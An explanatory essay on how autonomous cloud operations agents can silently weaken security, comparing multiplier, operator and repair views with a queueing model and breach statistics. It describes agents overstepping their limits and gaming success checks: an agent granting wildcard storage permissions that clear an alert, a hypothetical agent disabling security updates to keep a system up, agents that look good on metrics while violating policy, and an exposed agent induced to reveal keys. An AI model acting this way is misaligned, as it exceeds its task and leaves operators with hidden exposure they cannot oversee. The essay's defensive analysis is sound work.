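# How autonomous operations agents can silently weaken the security of the systems they manage

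## How configuration changes reach production and weaken security

Companies that offer a service over the internet usually run it on computers they rent from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure. The service depends on both its program code and its configuration, the many settings that determine which machines exist, how they connect, who may read which data and which events are logged. Engineers call the live system that customers use *production*, and they routinely change its configuration to add capacity, renew credentials or undo a faulty release.

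AI systems now do part of this work. An *operations agent* is an AI model in a loop with tools for inspecting and changing running infrastructure. Microsoft sells one as Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, or keeping services available), and AWS sells another as AWS Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent. Both are largely meant to shorten outages. The settings that control whether a service works often also control who else can access its data, so a repair can restore the service but leave it easier to attack.

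### The agent's loop

Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, describe how human operators handle an incident. They first detect a problem from an alert, a dashboard or a user's complaint. They then narrow the fault down to one component and work out its cause. Finally, they apply a fix, such as restarting a service, rolling back a recent change or editing a configuration file, and verify that the system has recovered.

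Operations agents follow much the same order. In an example from Microsoft, an agent receives an alert at 3:47 a.m. that a production application is using too much memory. It checks the monitoring data and finds that memory use has risen steadily for two hours to 94%. It finds no recent release in the deployment history, but its notes on past incidents include a case where a restart fixed the same symptom, so it proposes a restart. Once a person approves, the agent restarts the application, checks memory use again, finds it at 42% and marks the incident as resolved.

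To do this, the agent needs tools that read from the system and tools that change it. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment that gives agents 19 tools. Some return alerts, measurements, logs, server state and the source code of deployed programs. Others restart a service, give it more capacity, roll it back, change its configuration, or patch its source code and deploy the result. The environment starts the agent every two minutes with the full alert history and its own working files from earlier rounds.

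The loop ends with a check that determines what the agent counts as done. In Li and colleagues' system, a human operator first describes in plain language what a healthy application looks like, including which public addresses it must expose. A language model turns the description into *detectors*, small programs that continuously test the live system. When a detector fires, a second model instance starts work, and it stops when no detector is firing. It cannot rewrite the original health checks to declare success early. Tian and colleagues likewise count a repair as successful when the check for the fault's symptom returns to a healthy state and stays there. These checks are sensible tests of whether a service has recovered, but unless someone has added a security condition, they don't test who else can now reach the data.

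### Two routes to production

A change can reach production through files or through a direct command.

The first route is *infrastructure as code*, in which version-controlled files declare which cloud resources should exist and with which settings. HashiCorp's Terraform is a widely used tool for this, and the company's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* divides the work into writing, planning and applying. An engineer or an agent edits the files in a separate working copy. Terraform compares the edited files with the existing infrastructure and produces a plan, which, according to HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?*, describes everything it will create, update or destroy. The engineer or agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edit into the team's shared files, usually with the plan alongside. Colleagues read both to judge whether the plan does what the author intended, how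 risky it is and whether now is the time for it. After they approve and merge the edit, Terraform computes a final plan and applies it.

The final Terraform plan can differ from the one reviewers saw, for instance because somebody changed the infrastructure by hand in the meantime, so HashiCorp advises teams to review it again before applying it. By default, the apply command prints its plan and waits for a "yes", but HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* documents an `-auto-approve` option that skips this prompt. Terraform also skips the prompt when the user gives it a saved plan, since it treats that as approval. Automated pipelines commonly run Terraform in one of these ways, and the pull request review may then be the last time a person looks at the change.

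The second route goes directly through the *control plane*, the interfaces that people and programs use to create, change and delete infrastructure. People can reach it through a provider's web console or command-line tool. Kubernetes, widely used software for running an application across a cluster of machines, has its own control plane. Anyone with live credentials, meaning keys or tokens that the control plane accepts, can send it a command that takes effect within seconds. Engineers did this long before agents existed. AWS uses the nickname "ClickOps" for infrastructure that people set up through the console, the command line or their own scripts without matching code.

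Azure SRE Agent can make almost any change directly. Microsoft states that the agent can run any operation available in `az`, Azure's command-line tool, except for a short list of blocked commands. The documentation's examples include restarting a web application, resizing a machine and creating a role assignment, which gives a person or program a set of permissions. The agent is otherwise limited only by locks on particular resources and by the permissions its own identity holds in Azure. If that identity may assign roles, the agent can widen access with one command.

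Permission and approval are separate controls. In Microsoft's system, permissions determine which resources the agent can reach, and the *run mode* determines whether it needs approval before acting. In review mode, the agent proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, and agents default to it. However, new incident response plans default to autonomous mode, and a plan's setting overrides the agent's. AWS says its Ops Agent runs no repair until someone has approved the exact operation, the target and the steps for undoing it.

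Instead of making a repair itself, an agent can open a work item for an engineer or start a pipeline that applies a change from files. A direct command changes the running configuration but not the files that declare it. This difference is called *drift*, and an engineer who reads only the files will be wrong about what is running in production.

### Security posture and misconfiguration

NIST, the US standards agency, defines *security posture* in its glossary as a property of a whole enterprise, covering its networks, information and systems, and the people, equipment and policies that defend them. For a single running system, the term has a narrower meaning: how well the system's current settings, permissions and monitoring protect it from attack. Posture can change without an attack, just as a building becomes less secure when somebody props open a back door.

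A *misconfiguration* is a valid setting that works as written but leaves a system more exposed than its owner intends. It differs from a typing mistake, such as a misspelled field, which Terraform or the cloud provider will usually reject.

Overly broad permissions matter most for the example below. They violate *least privilege*, the principle that each person, program or agent should have only the permissions its task needs. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) includes least privilege among the conditions a production configuration must meet, along with encryption of data in storage and in transit.

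Public exposure goes further, since it removes the need for any permission. AWS keeps files in containers called buckets, and each bucket can have a policy with a field for who may use it. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM and Amazon S3* explains that a wildcard in that field opens the bucket to anyone, including people without an AWS account. Since April 2023, every new bucket has started with settings that block public access and override such a policy, according to AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied (403 Forbidden) errors in Amazon S3*. Exposing a new bucket therefore takes two changes, one to those settings and one to the policy. Older buckets may lack this protection.

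Without authentication, a database or internal dashboard answers any request that reaches it, with no login required. Without encryption, anyone who can intercept the traffic or copy the disk can read the data. A repair can introduce either problem. For example, if a service cannot connect because a security certificate has expired, either turning off the certificate check or renewing the certificate restores the connection.

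Disabling logging removes the record that defenders would use to detect an intrusion, though it gives an attacker no new way in. If a server is failing because its disk is full, an agent could free space by switching off the audit log, and the server would recover.

### One error, two repairs

Suppose a reporting service builds a sales summary every night from files in the `sales` folder of a bucket named `example-company-data`. An engineer tidying up old permissions removes one that the service still uses. That night the report fails with "access denied", and an alert starts an operations agent.

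AWS refuses every request by default. A request succeeds only if some policy contains an `Allow` statement that covers it and no policy contains a `Deny` statement that applies. AWS's example of the error message for a missing `Allow` includes the identity that made the request and the reason for the refusal, "because no identity-based policy allows the s3:GetObject action". The `s3:GetObject` action reads a file from S3, AWS's storage service. The example message does not include the bucket or the folder, but the agent can find those in the service's own settings or code.

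The remedy in AWS's documentation is to update the policy with an `Allow` statement. How much that statement should cover is up to whoever writes it. A narrow version looks like this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-company-data/sales/*"
}
```

It permits only reading files in one folder. The long string in the last line is the folder's address in AWS's notation, and the asterisk stands for any file inside it. Statements like this are standard. AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon S3* uses one to let a group of users read the `readonly` folder and nothing else in the bucket.

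The broad version is shorter:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

Here the asterisks stand for every storage action and every resource. AWS also provides a ready-made policy, *AmazonS3FullAccess*, which grants the same permissions plus a related family of actions, and an administrator can attach it to any user or role. When several rules block a request, the error message gives only one of the reasons, so a narrow fix may take several rounds, with a new error after each attempt until the last. The broad statement grants every missing storage permission at once, and nobody has to find out which folder the service reads.

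The agent checks its work by running the report again. The service requests a file from the `sales` folder, and AWS looks for an `Allow` statement that covers reading that file. Either repair provides one, so the service receives the file, the report builds and the alert clears.

The two repairs differ only in how they treat requests that the reporting service never makes. The broad statement also lets the service's identity read the payroll bucket, delete backups, rewrite bucket policies and turn off access logging, unless a `Deny` statement elsewhere forbids it. The health check attempts none of these actions. It tests only whether the policy allows everything the service needs, so both repairs pass. Least privilege also requires the policy to allow as little as possible beyond those needs, and only the narrow repair meets that requirement.

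The extra access is a *side effect*, a change an agent makes beyond what its task required. It does no harm while the reporting service behaves normally. But an attacker who takes over the service through a flaw in its code can do anything the service's identity is permitted to do. The narrow repair would limit the attacker to the sales files, while the broad one would expose the company's entire file storage and let the attacker lift the block on public access and open the buckets to everyone.

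The agent sees an error message when it grants too little permission, but not when it grants too much, because the service then works. If it had granted access to the wrong folder, the report would have failed again within seconds and the agent would have tried something else.

Microsoft's training exercise *Optimizing Azure Reliability using Azure SRE Agent* follows nearly the same sequence. The learner breaks a product catalogue by switching off the identity it uses to log in to its database. The agent traces the errors to the missing identity and proposes to create a new one and give it a "Data Contributor" role over the whole database account. The learner approves each command. The agent then restarts the application and confirms that its health page shows "healthy" and its product page returns eight products. The role allows the application to write data as well as read it. The application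 may well need to write data, which would make the role a reasonable choice, but the final checks don't show whether it does because they only read data.

### Silent and visible damage

*Silent degradation* is a loss of security that a system's ordinary health checks and alerts do not detect. The broad repair is a clear example, because it improves every measurement the operators watch while weakening security.

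Operators usually notice outages and deletions quickly. If an agent deletes a production database, requests fail, alerts fire and customers complain, often within minutes. The damage may be severe, even permanent, but the operators know it happened and roughly when. Silent degradation, such as a change that grants excessive permissions, produces no such signs, so it can last until someone reviews the permissions or an attacker uses them.

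Li and colleagues point out that operators also notice many ordinary failures late, because the system keeps running in a degraded state. But a service that is slowly running out of memory will eventually respond slowly or crash, and operators already measure both, whereas a permission that nobody has used yet causes neither.

Whether a change counts as silent degradation depends on the signal it produces, not the type of command that caused it. Customers notice nothing when an agent deletes the destination for audit logs, so the deletion is silent if no alert covers the logs themselves. Vendors' built-in limits do not match this distinction exactly. Microsoft blocks its agent from running any delete or remove command, which prevents much visible damage, and from running commands on Azure's store of passwords and keys. However, an agent with the necessary permissions can still create a role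 assignment.

A silent change can still leave a trace. Azure SRE Agent records each command with its time, trigger and result, and AWS keeps a comparable record of its own agent's actions. Anyone who searched those records for the night of the failed report would find the broad grant, but the cleared alert gives them no reason to search. The grant can also remove an existing warning. One example AWS gives of the monitoring its agent may recommend is a filter that tracks unusual patterns of "access denied" errors. Under the narrow permission, an intruder who used the reporting service's identity to try one bucket after another would have produced a run of these errors, but the broad grant lets every attempt succeed, so no errors appear.

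### Where the safeguards sit

If the change went through infrastructure-as-code, the broad statement would appear as a few added lines in a pull request, and again in the plan, before it took effect. *Policy-as-code* works at this stage, using security rules written as programs that automatically accept or reject a proposed change. Khan and colleagues give the example of a rule that no storage bucket may be publicly readable. *Change review*, in which someone other than the author approves a proposed change, also happens here, when a colleague reads the pull request.

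When an agent changes production by direct command, there is no pull request to review. A person reviews the change only if the agent's run mode includes an approve-or-deny prompt, and automatic rules apply only if the control plane enforces them, as AWS does with its block on public buckets. *Drift detection* runs after a change by either route and compares the running configuration with the declared one. It can expose a broad grant that an agent made by direct command, but not one made through the configuration files, because then the two configurations match.

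## Three views of agents that can change infrastructure

Engineers were granting overly broad permissions long before AI agents existed, often to make an error go away, as the agent in the storage example did. Serious people disagree about whether handing this work to agents would make such mistakes more common, leave them about as common as before, or help companies correct the ones they already have.

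### Agents multiply familiar mistakes

On the *multiplier view*, agents make the same configuration mistakes as people, but many more of them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026) comes closest to setting out this view in full. It surveys the security risks of letting AI write and deploy software from plain-language requests, and reports that generated configuration usually works but may leave networks open, storage unencrypted or permissions too broad, even when the user asked for a secure version.

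They trace part of the problem to the public code repositories that models learn from, where such settings are common. One example is running a program as `root`, the account with full administrator rights, which avoids many permission errors. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) also considers public code with permissive defaults a plausible source of the weaknesses in generated configuration.

Speed and reuse then spread the habit. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) found that agents on a Harvard computing cluster issued commands at 20.8 times the human rate. Jha et al. write that a weak setting can end up in a reusable template, and from there in many environments and many customers' systems.

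The view's remaining argument is about how success is measured. According to *Beyond Task Completion* (2025), cloud operations agents can look good while violating policies or skipping checks, because the usual evaluations measure task outcomes and efficiency. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other security agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because installing them requires a reboot. David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit made a similar point about software teams in Nolan's *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (2026). He said companies can easily measure how much more code they produce with AI, but not what that code causes later.

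*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents finish a repair as well as getting the system working again. It gave 18 combinations of agent and model three attempts at each of 12 infrastructure tasks. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, for instance through a restart, and 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up after themselves. They therefore did worst on cleanup, the work that a service's users would be least likely to notice. However, the three sets of checks came from different mixes of tasks, and a leftover file is not necessarily a security weakness.

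Jha et al. also describe how a request for a temporary exception can do lasting harm. A developer in a hurry asks an agent to ignore certificate validation for now. If the agent can only propose changes, a reviewer may object, but if it can change shared infrastructure directly, the exception takes effect at once and may stay in place because nobody has asked the agent to remove it later. Jha et al. concede that researchers have hardly measured how often developers make such requests.

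### An agent is one more operator

The *operator view* treats an agent as another member of the operations staff. In this view, if an agent does damage, someone gave it too much access or didn't check its changes, and a person with the same access could have done the same damage. Amazon took this view in February 2026 when it blamed an outage involving its coding agent Kiro on a misconfigured role, "the same issue that could occur with any developer tool". Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the error but pointed out that an agent had made it.

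In March Amazon responded to reports about outages on its shopping site. One outage had involved an AI tool that gave an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and faulted its own systems for letting one user's error spread further than it should have.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and elsewhere, makes the strongest technical case for controls outside the model. The paper recommends treating the model inside an agent as untrusted, the way an operating system treats the programs it runs, and using software outside the model to limit what it may do. Those limits should hold whether a forbidden action results from an attacker's manipulation, a model's error or a badly chosen goal. A company could then block an agent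 from making a storage bucket public without first working out why it tried.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, takes a similar view in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, so companies should apply to models the controls they have refined for powerful insiders: an established identity, limited privileges, logs and boundaries that contain the damage. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Nadella told an audience in Sydney in November that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does. Neely adds that an analyst does not get signing rights on the treasury account just for being brilliant.

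Unlike Amazon, which compares an AI tool with any other developer tool, Nadella stresses that engineers cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular code as they could with older software. He sees this as a reason to put the controls outside the model.

Amazon and Microsoft both sell agents, and this view places much of the responsibility on whoever configures them. The six security agencies, which do not sell agents, also recommend least privilege and managing AI within existing security frameworks. However, they warn that controls designed for people do not always work for agents, and Zheng and colleagues reject treating agents as ordinary users.

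The comparison with an employee is also weak when it comes to permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a phone app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, while an agent's tasks change with each request. An engineer's tasks change too, but companies have long given senior engineers broad access and relied on their judgement. A company that treats the model as untrusted cannot do that, so it has to decide what the agent may access, either in advance or as each fault arises.

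### Agents can repair more than they break

The *repair view* holds that an agent working through a backlog of known weaknesses could leave a company safer even if some of its own changes are bad. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) reviews earlier studies of infrastructure code written by people and concludes that misconfiguration is "endemic" in it. Many weaknesses stay open after they are found, because fixing them is slow and competes with an operations team's other work.

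*SHIELDS* (2026) describes a group of agents that corrects insecure operating system settings. The agents scan a machine against a detailed baseline of secure settings published by the US Defense Information Systems Agency, devise corrections, review them for safety and validate the result. When a command fails or the scanner still reports a problem, they adjust the correction and try again.

This loop closely resembles the one that produced the broad storage grant, except that it tests the security settings instead of the service's health. If the multiplier view is right that agents pursue whatever their operators measure, operators can get them to pursue security by measuring it. They would still need to check that the service works, since a hardened setting can break it.

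Several companies already use or sell agents for defence. At Figma, which makes design software, agents investigate security alerts, search past incidents and prepare code fixes. InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* (2026) reports that engineers there now resolve complex alerts about 70% faster. Mboizi's *Cloudflare and CrowdStrike Bring AI Agents Into the Cyber Defense Fight* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, a network services company, uses an OpenAI model to automate finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The software-delivery company Harness aims to cut the time between discovering a vulnerability and deploying a fix from weeks to hours, according to SC Media's *Harness launches AI agents to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026).

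These examples support the view only in part. Harness's agents look for flaws in program code rather than correcting cloud permissions, and its figure is a target. Its agents also submit their fixes as pull requests for developers to approve, which is a common arrangement. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that defensive agents are less autonomous than offensive ones because they often need human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) set a similar condition in July, writing that the greatest benefits will come from thoughtful deployment under effective governance and strong security controls. The case is therefore stronger for agents that propose repairs than for agents that apply them unsupervised.

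### A model of open weaknesses

A short formula helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a company makes *r* configuration changes a day, and a share *p* of them weaken security. Checks block a share *c* of the weakening changes before deployment. The rest reach production, where each stays open for an average of *T* days until somebody repairs it. The average number of weaknesses open at any time is then

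W = r × p × (1 − c) × T

This is an instance of Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues. If a shop admits 12 customers an hour and each stays for half an hour, it holds six customers on average. The law gives a long-run average and requires the rates to stay reasonably steady.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company makes 20 changes a day and 2% of them weaken security, or 0.4 a day. If checks block 70% of these, 0.12 a day get through, or about one every eight days. If each weakness stays open for 30 days, the company has 3.6 open weaknesses on average. The table shows what happens if agents then increase the number of changes tenfold.

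| Case | r (changes a day) | p (share that weaken) | c (share blocked) | T (days open) | W (open weaknesses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 20 | 2% | 70% | 30 | 3.6 |
| Ten times the changes | 200 | 2% | 70% | 30 | 36 |
| Ten times the changes, better blocking | 200 | 2% | 97% | 30 | 3.6 |
| Ten times the changes, faster repair | 200 | 2% | 70% | 3 | 3.6 |
| Ten times the changes, some of each | 200 | 2% | 90% | 9 | 3.6 |

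Raising *c* from 70% to 97% is a larger improvement than it may look, because the checks would have to let through only 3% of weakening changes instead of 30%. That is a tenfold reduction, as large as cutting the repair time from 30 days to 3.

### Which term each view disputes

In the multiplier view, both *r* and *p* would rise. If agents made ten times as many changes and 4% of those changes weakened security, the company would have 72 open weaknesses. Blocking may also become less effective, because people who must approve many requests examine each one less carefully, which Jha et al. call approval fatigue. If *c* also fell to 50%, the total would reach 120.

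How far *r* would rise is uncertain. The Harvard figure counts every command, including those that only read a file, so it does not measure the rate of configuration changes. Some of an agent's changes will also replace changes that an engineer would have made.

According to the operator view, people and agents with the same permissions and procedures weaken security about equally often, so *p* does not depend on which of them makes the change. The company is responsible for improving the other terms. After the Kiro outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, which should raise *c*. Nadella wants every meaningful action to leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read, which could shorten *T*.

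But even if the operator view is right about *p*, the table's second row still applies. An agent that makes as many errors per change as an engineer, but ten times as many changes, leaves ten times as many weaknesses open unless the company improves its checks or its repairs. The fact that a person could have made the same error may settle who was at fault for one incident, but it does not show that total exposure will stay the same.

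The repair view is mainly about *T*. If agents brought the average down to one day, a company making 200 changes a day would have 1.2 open weaknesses, a third of what it had before. Agents could also close weaknesses that predate them. But each repair is also a configuration change, so it adds to *r* and can introduce a new weakness.

*T* also includes the time before anyone notices a weakness, which may be most of *T* when the degradation is silent. Suppose a weakness goes unnoticed for 25 of the 30 days and then takes 5 days to repair. An agent that repaired every known weakness instantly would reduce *T* only to 25 days, and at 200 changes a day the company would still have 30 weaknesses open. Harness's target covers only the time after discovery, and Figma's engineers start from an alert, which silent degradation does not produce. To shorten the unnoticed period, an agent has to look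 for weaknesses, as the scanner in SHIELDS does.

### What the model leaves out

The model counts every weakness equally, although weaknesses differ enormously in severity. A company with 36 trivial weaknesses may be safer than one with a single open customer database. Automatic severity ratings don't fully solve this. In *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (Markovic, 2026), an AI agent re-examined 9,967 cloud findings rated as high severity and changed the rating of 75% of them, usually to a lower one. About half of its verdicts relied on evidence beyond the flagged resource.

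That second figure suggests that the severity of a weakness often depends on what surrounds it. The broad storage permission matters far more if the reporting service is reachable from the internet and has a flaw in its code. Two weaknesses that look minor separately can together give an attacker a route to the data, which a count of weaknesses would not show.

Severity also matters when comparing the views. Tight permissions limit how bad a mistake can be, which supports the operator view even where *W* does not fall. Repair agents can help by fixing the worst problems first. *JAF* (2026) describes agents that decide which cloud misconfigurations a company must fix and how urgently. An average repair time of 30 days is much less worrying if the dangerous weaknesses are fixed within hours and only the harmless ones remain for months.

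The model also doesn't account for whether mistakes happen separately or together. At 200 changes a day, a 2% share means an average of four weakening changes a day. If the mistakes are unrelated, nearly every day will have eight or fewer. But if each day's 200 changes all copy one template, and the template is weak one day in fifty, the company has 49 days with no weakening changes and then 200 in one day. The average is still four a day.

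Jha et al. give reason to expect some of this clustering, since they describe the weaknesses in generated configuration as systematic and say reusable templates can spread them. Using models from several vendors might not help much, because Shaw found broadly similar rates of flagged settings across models from six vendors. Training on much the same public code could explain this, though similar rates do not prove that the models make the same mistakes.

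Clustering also affects blocking and repair. A rule that recognises the template's flaw stops all 200 changes, but without that rule they may all get through. Once somebody finds the flaw, they can repair every copy by correcting the template and reapplying it. Until then, a long run without problems is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the risk of each change were independent.

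## How often misconfiguration leads to a breach

Open weaknesses do damage only if somebody exploits them. If each one has a chance *h* of leading to a breach in a given year, a company with *W* open weaknesses should expect about *W* × *h* breaches a year from this source. For 36 weaknesses, that is about one breach every 28 years if *h* is 0.1%, and nearly two a year if *h* is 5%. Both values of *h* are invented, because the large breach reports don't estimate it. They give the share of breaches that involved a misconfiguration.

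Those shares range from about 1% to more than half. Much of the gap comes from what each publisher counts as a misconfiguration and whose systems it can see.

### Three meanings of the claim

When people say that a misconfiguration caused a breach, they may mean that the intruder got in through it, for example through an administration page that anyone on the internet can open without a password.

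They may instead mean that the misconfiguration made an intrusion worse. The broad storage permission would do this if an attacker took over the reporting service through a flaw in its code. An investigator who records only how the attacker got in would file this case under software vulnerabilities.

Reports of a breach may also cover cases where data was exposed but no intruder is known. For example, a researcher finds an open database and tells the owner, who closes it, but nobody can say whether anyone else had looked. Scanner findings, including those in configuration written by AI models, are even weaker evidence of a breach, because a scanner flags a bad setting even in a file that no one has deployed.

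### What Verizon counts

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. It covers November 2024 to October 2025 and includes more than 31,000 security incidents, of which 22,625 were breaches. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party.

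Its most quoted finding is that 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software vulnerability and 13% with credential abuse, such as logging in with a stolen password. Phishing accounts for another 16%, and pretexting, in which the attacker deceives someone in a live conversation, for 6%. These figures don't show how common misconfiguration is, because they exclude all breaches that Verizon attributes to employees' errors, which include misconfiguration, or to deliberate misuse of their access.

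Verizon reports that 13% of error breaches involved a misconfiguration, in a comparison of world regions later in its report. This figure is unrelated to the 13% for credential abuse. Verizon places 1,750 breaches in its errors category, so roughly 230 breaches, or about 1% of the total, involved a misconfiguration.

That 1% is a narrow measure because Verizon uses "misconfiguration" only for cases in which somebody puts a data store on the internet without appropriate access controls. An overly broad permission or a disabled audit log would not count. Security researchers find most of the exposed data stores and try to warn the owners, so the figure mainly covers exposures, not break-ins. Verizon says it doesn't know how often people with worse intentions found and copied the same data.

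The share of breaches caused by misconfiguration also doesn't measure how much data they expose. Misdelivery, or sending data to the wrong recipient, accounts for 61% of breaches caused by error, nearly five times as many as misconfiguration. But Verizon considers misconfiguration arguably more worrying, because a misdirected attachment usually exposes little, while an unsecured cloud database can hold terabytes of personal data.

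The yearly changes also don't show whether companies are becoming more careful, because Verizon's sample changes too. Errors fell from 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. But for the latest edition Verizon collected many more cases in bulk from extortion campaigns and ransomware groups, which lowers the share of everything else. Verizon's *Miscellaneous Errors*, a chapter of the 2024 edition, reports that error breaches had increased about fivefold in a year, partly because contributors shared more data.

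### Cloud providers and incident responders

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) found that misconfiguration was the way in for 21% of the intrusions Google observed on its own cloud in the second half of 2025. It was the way in for only 7% of the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled across the major clouds and online software services in that period.

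The difference might come from the choice of cases. It can't come from double counting, because both charts assign each incident a single method of entry. The Google Cloud intrusions include opportunistic ones, in which attackers look for any open system and use it to mine cryptocurrency. Companies tend to hire Mandiant for more serious incidents. In 73% of its cases the attackers went after data, and in 83% they got in by abusing an identity, for instance by phoning a help desk and posing as an employee. Attackers who can get a password reset this way have less need to find a misconfigured system.

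Even in Mandiant's cases, the 7% leaves out some misconfigurations. Some intruders used stolen tokens to enter code repositories and found unsecured database credentials there, which they used to get further access. Mandiant filed these cases under stolen credentials because that was how the intruders first got in.

The Google Cloud chart attributes 21% of intrusions to misconfiguration, but it lists weak or absent credentials (27.2%) and exposed interfaces (4.9%) separately. A service that requires no password is misconfigured in the sense used here, though one with an easily guessed password may not be. The three categories total 53.1%, so misconfiguration could account for anything from a fifth to a half of these intrusions, depending on how much of the other two categories is counted.

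In May 2026, Microsoft gave a figure at the upper end of the range, saying that more than half of successful attacks on cloud-native workloads (programs built to run on platforms such as Kubernetes) stem from misconfigurations. It defines an *exploitable misconfiguration* as public exposure combined with missing or weak authentication and authorisation, which includes much of what Google lists separately. Microsoft based the figure on data from its security product Defender for Cloud and did not publish the number of attacks behind it.

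| Source | Whose cases | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Breaches reported by almost 100 contributors | Data stores put online without appropriate access controls | About 1% |
| Google Cloud (Mandiant's cases) | Clients using major clouds and online software | Entry through badly configured applications or infrastructure | 7% |
| Google Cloud (its own platform) | Intrusions on Google Cloud | Entry through misconfiguration | 21% |
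| Google Cloud (its own platform) | The same intrusions | As above, plus weak or absent credentials and exposed interfaces | 53% |
| Microsoft | Attacks on cloud-native workloads seen by its security product | Misconfigurations, chiefly public exposure with weak or no login | More than half |

The share of intrusions that Google attributes to misconfiguration fell from 29.4% in the first half of 2025 to 21% in the second. Google suggests that automated guardrails have made such errors harder to exploit. That may be right, but the share would also have fallen if attackers had found more ways in elsewhere. For example, if misconfigurations led to 29 of 100 intrusions in the first half and 29 of 140 in the second, their share would have dropped to 21% without any fall in their number. Google does report a steep rise in the exploitation of third-party software over the same months, but it doesn't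 publish the number of incidents.

### AI applications with open doors

Microsoft's account is most useful for its examples, several of which involve software for running AI agents. Mage AI is an open-source platform for building data and AI pipelines. When a team installed it on Kubernetes with the official package, the default settings exposed its web page to the internet with no login. Anyone who visited the page could run commands through an account with nearly complete control of the cluster, and Microsoft saw attackers do this. The team's only mistake was to accept the defaults, which Mage AI has since changed to require authentication.

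Another example, kagent, includes an agent that helps operate a Kubernetes cluster. By default, it is not exposed to the internet, but it also doesn't require a login. If a team makes it public, any visitor can ask the agent to start a highly privileged program or reveal stored keys. The visitor needs no account because the agent already has the permissions. Microsoft demonstrated this attack but did not report that criminals had used it.

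Microsoft also found that 15% of remote MCP servers, which connect agents to tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, allow access to sensitive internal data without a login. Through some of the exposed servers it observed, outsiders could reach HR systems and private code. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the exposed servers attackers have used.

### Counting one cause or several

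Most breaches involve several steps, and a publisher has to decide whether to count only the first. Verizon reports that credential abuse was the first step in 13% of breaches and occurred at some point in 39%. The first-step figure also depends on the list of categories. When Verizon added pretexting to the list this year, credential abuse's share of first steps fell from 16% to 13% for the same breaches.

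Verizon offers no matching pair of figures for misconfiguration, so its data don't show how often a bad setting made a breach worse. The closest evidence concerns *privilege escalation*, in which an intruder with an ordinary account gains the powers of an administrator. Verizon studied a group of incidents with enough detail to trace this step, and in 83% of them the intruder gained those powers without exploiting a software vulnerability. The non-profit Center for Internet Security, in *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), concludes that attackers often rely on misconfigurations, excessive permissions and credential abuse instead.

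They probably do, but the 83% doesn't measure how often they rely on each. As Verizon words it, the figure would also include incidents in which the intruder never escalated privileges. One of the most common techniques in these incidents was copying passwords from a Windows computer's memory, which may depend as much on how Windows works as on bad settings.

Verizon also reports on maps of who can control which accounts and machines inside an organisation. In 16% of the organisations studied, an attacker with an ordinary account had roughly an 80% or better chance of taking over a key administrative account or system. This makes it plausible that excessive permissions turn small intrusions into large ones, though the finding describes possible attacks rather than observed ones.

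### Surveys and the companies that publish them

Security vendors also often survey managers about whether their company had a cloud incident in the past year and what caused it. Managers can report only the incidents they know about, so the surveys miss most silent degradation. A company with good monitoring notices more incidents and may therefore look worse than a careless one. The stated cause is often the opinion of someone who didn't investigate the incident.

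Even if every answer is accurate, the share of breached companies that had a misconfiguration doesn't show whether misconfiguration raises the risk of a breach. Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies have a serious misconfiguration, and 100 of the 1,000 suffer a breach. If 90 of those 100 have a misconfiguration, a vendor can truthfully announce that 90% of breached companies had one. But the breach rate is 10% both for companies with a misconfiguration (90 of 900) and for those without one (10 of 100), so these figures give no sign that misconfiguration raised the risk. To find out whether it does, a researcher needs data on the companies that had no breach and must rule out other differences between the groups.

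Collections of breaches have the same gap, since they include no companies that stayed safe. Verizon acknowledges that its data can show correlation at best and says randomised trials are the proper way to prove causes. TrendAI's *2026 Cyber Risk Report* (2026) similarly warns that its figures describe TrendAI's own customers, who are not a representative sample, and that its explanations are its analysts' judgement.

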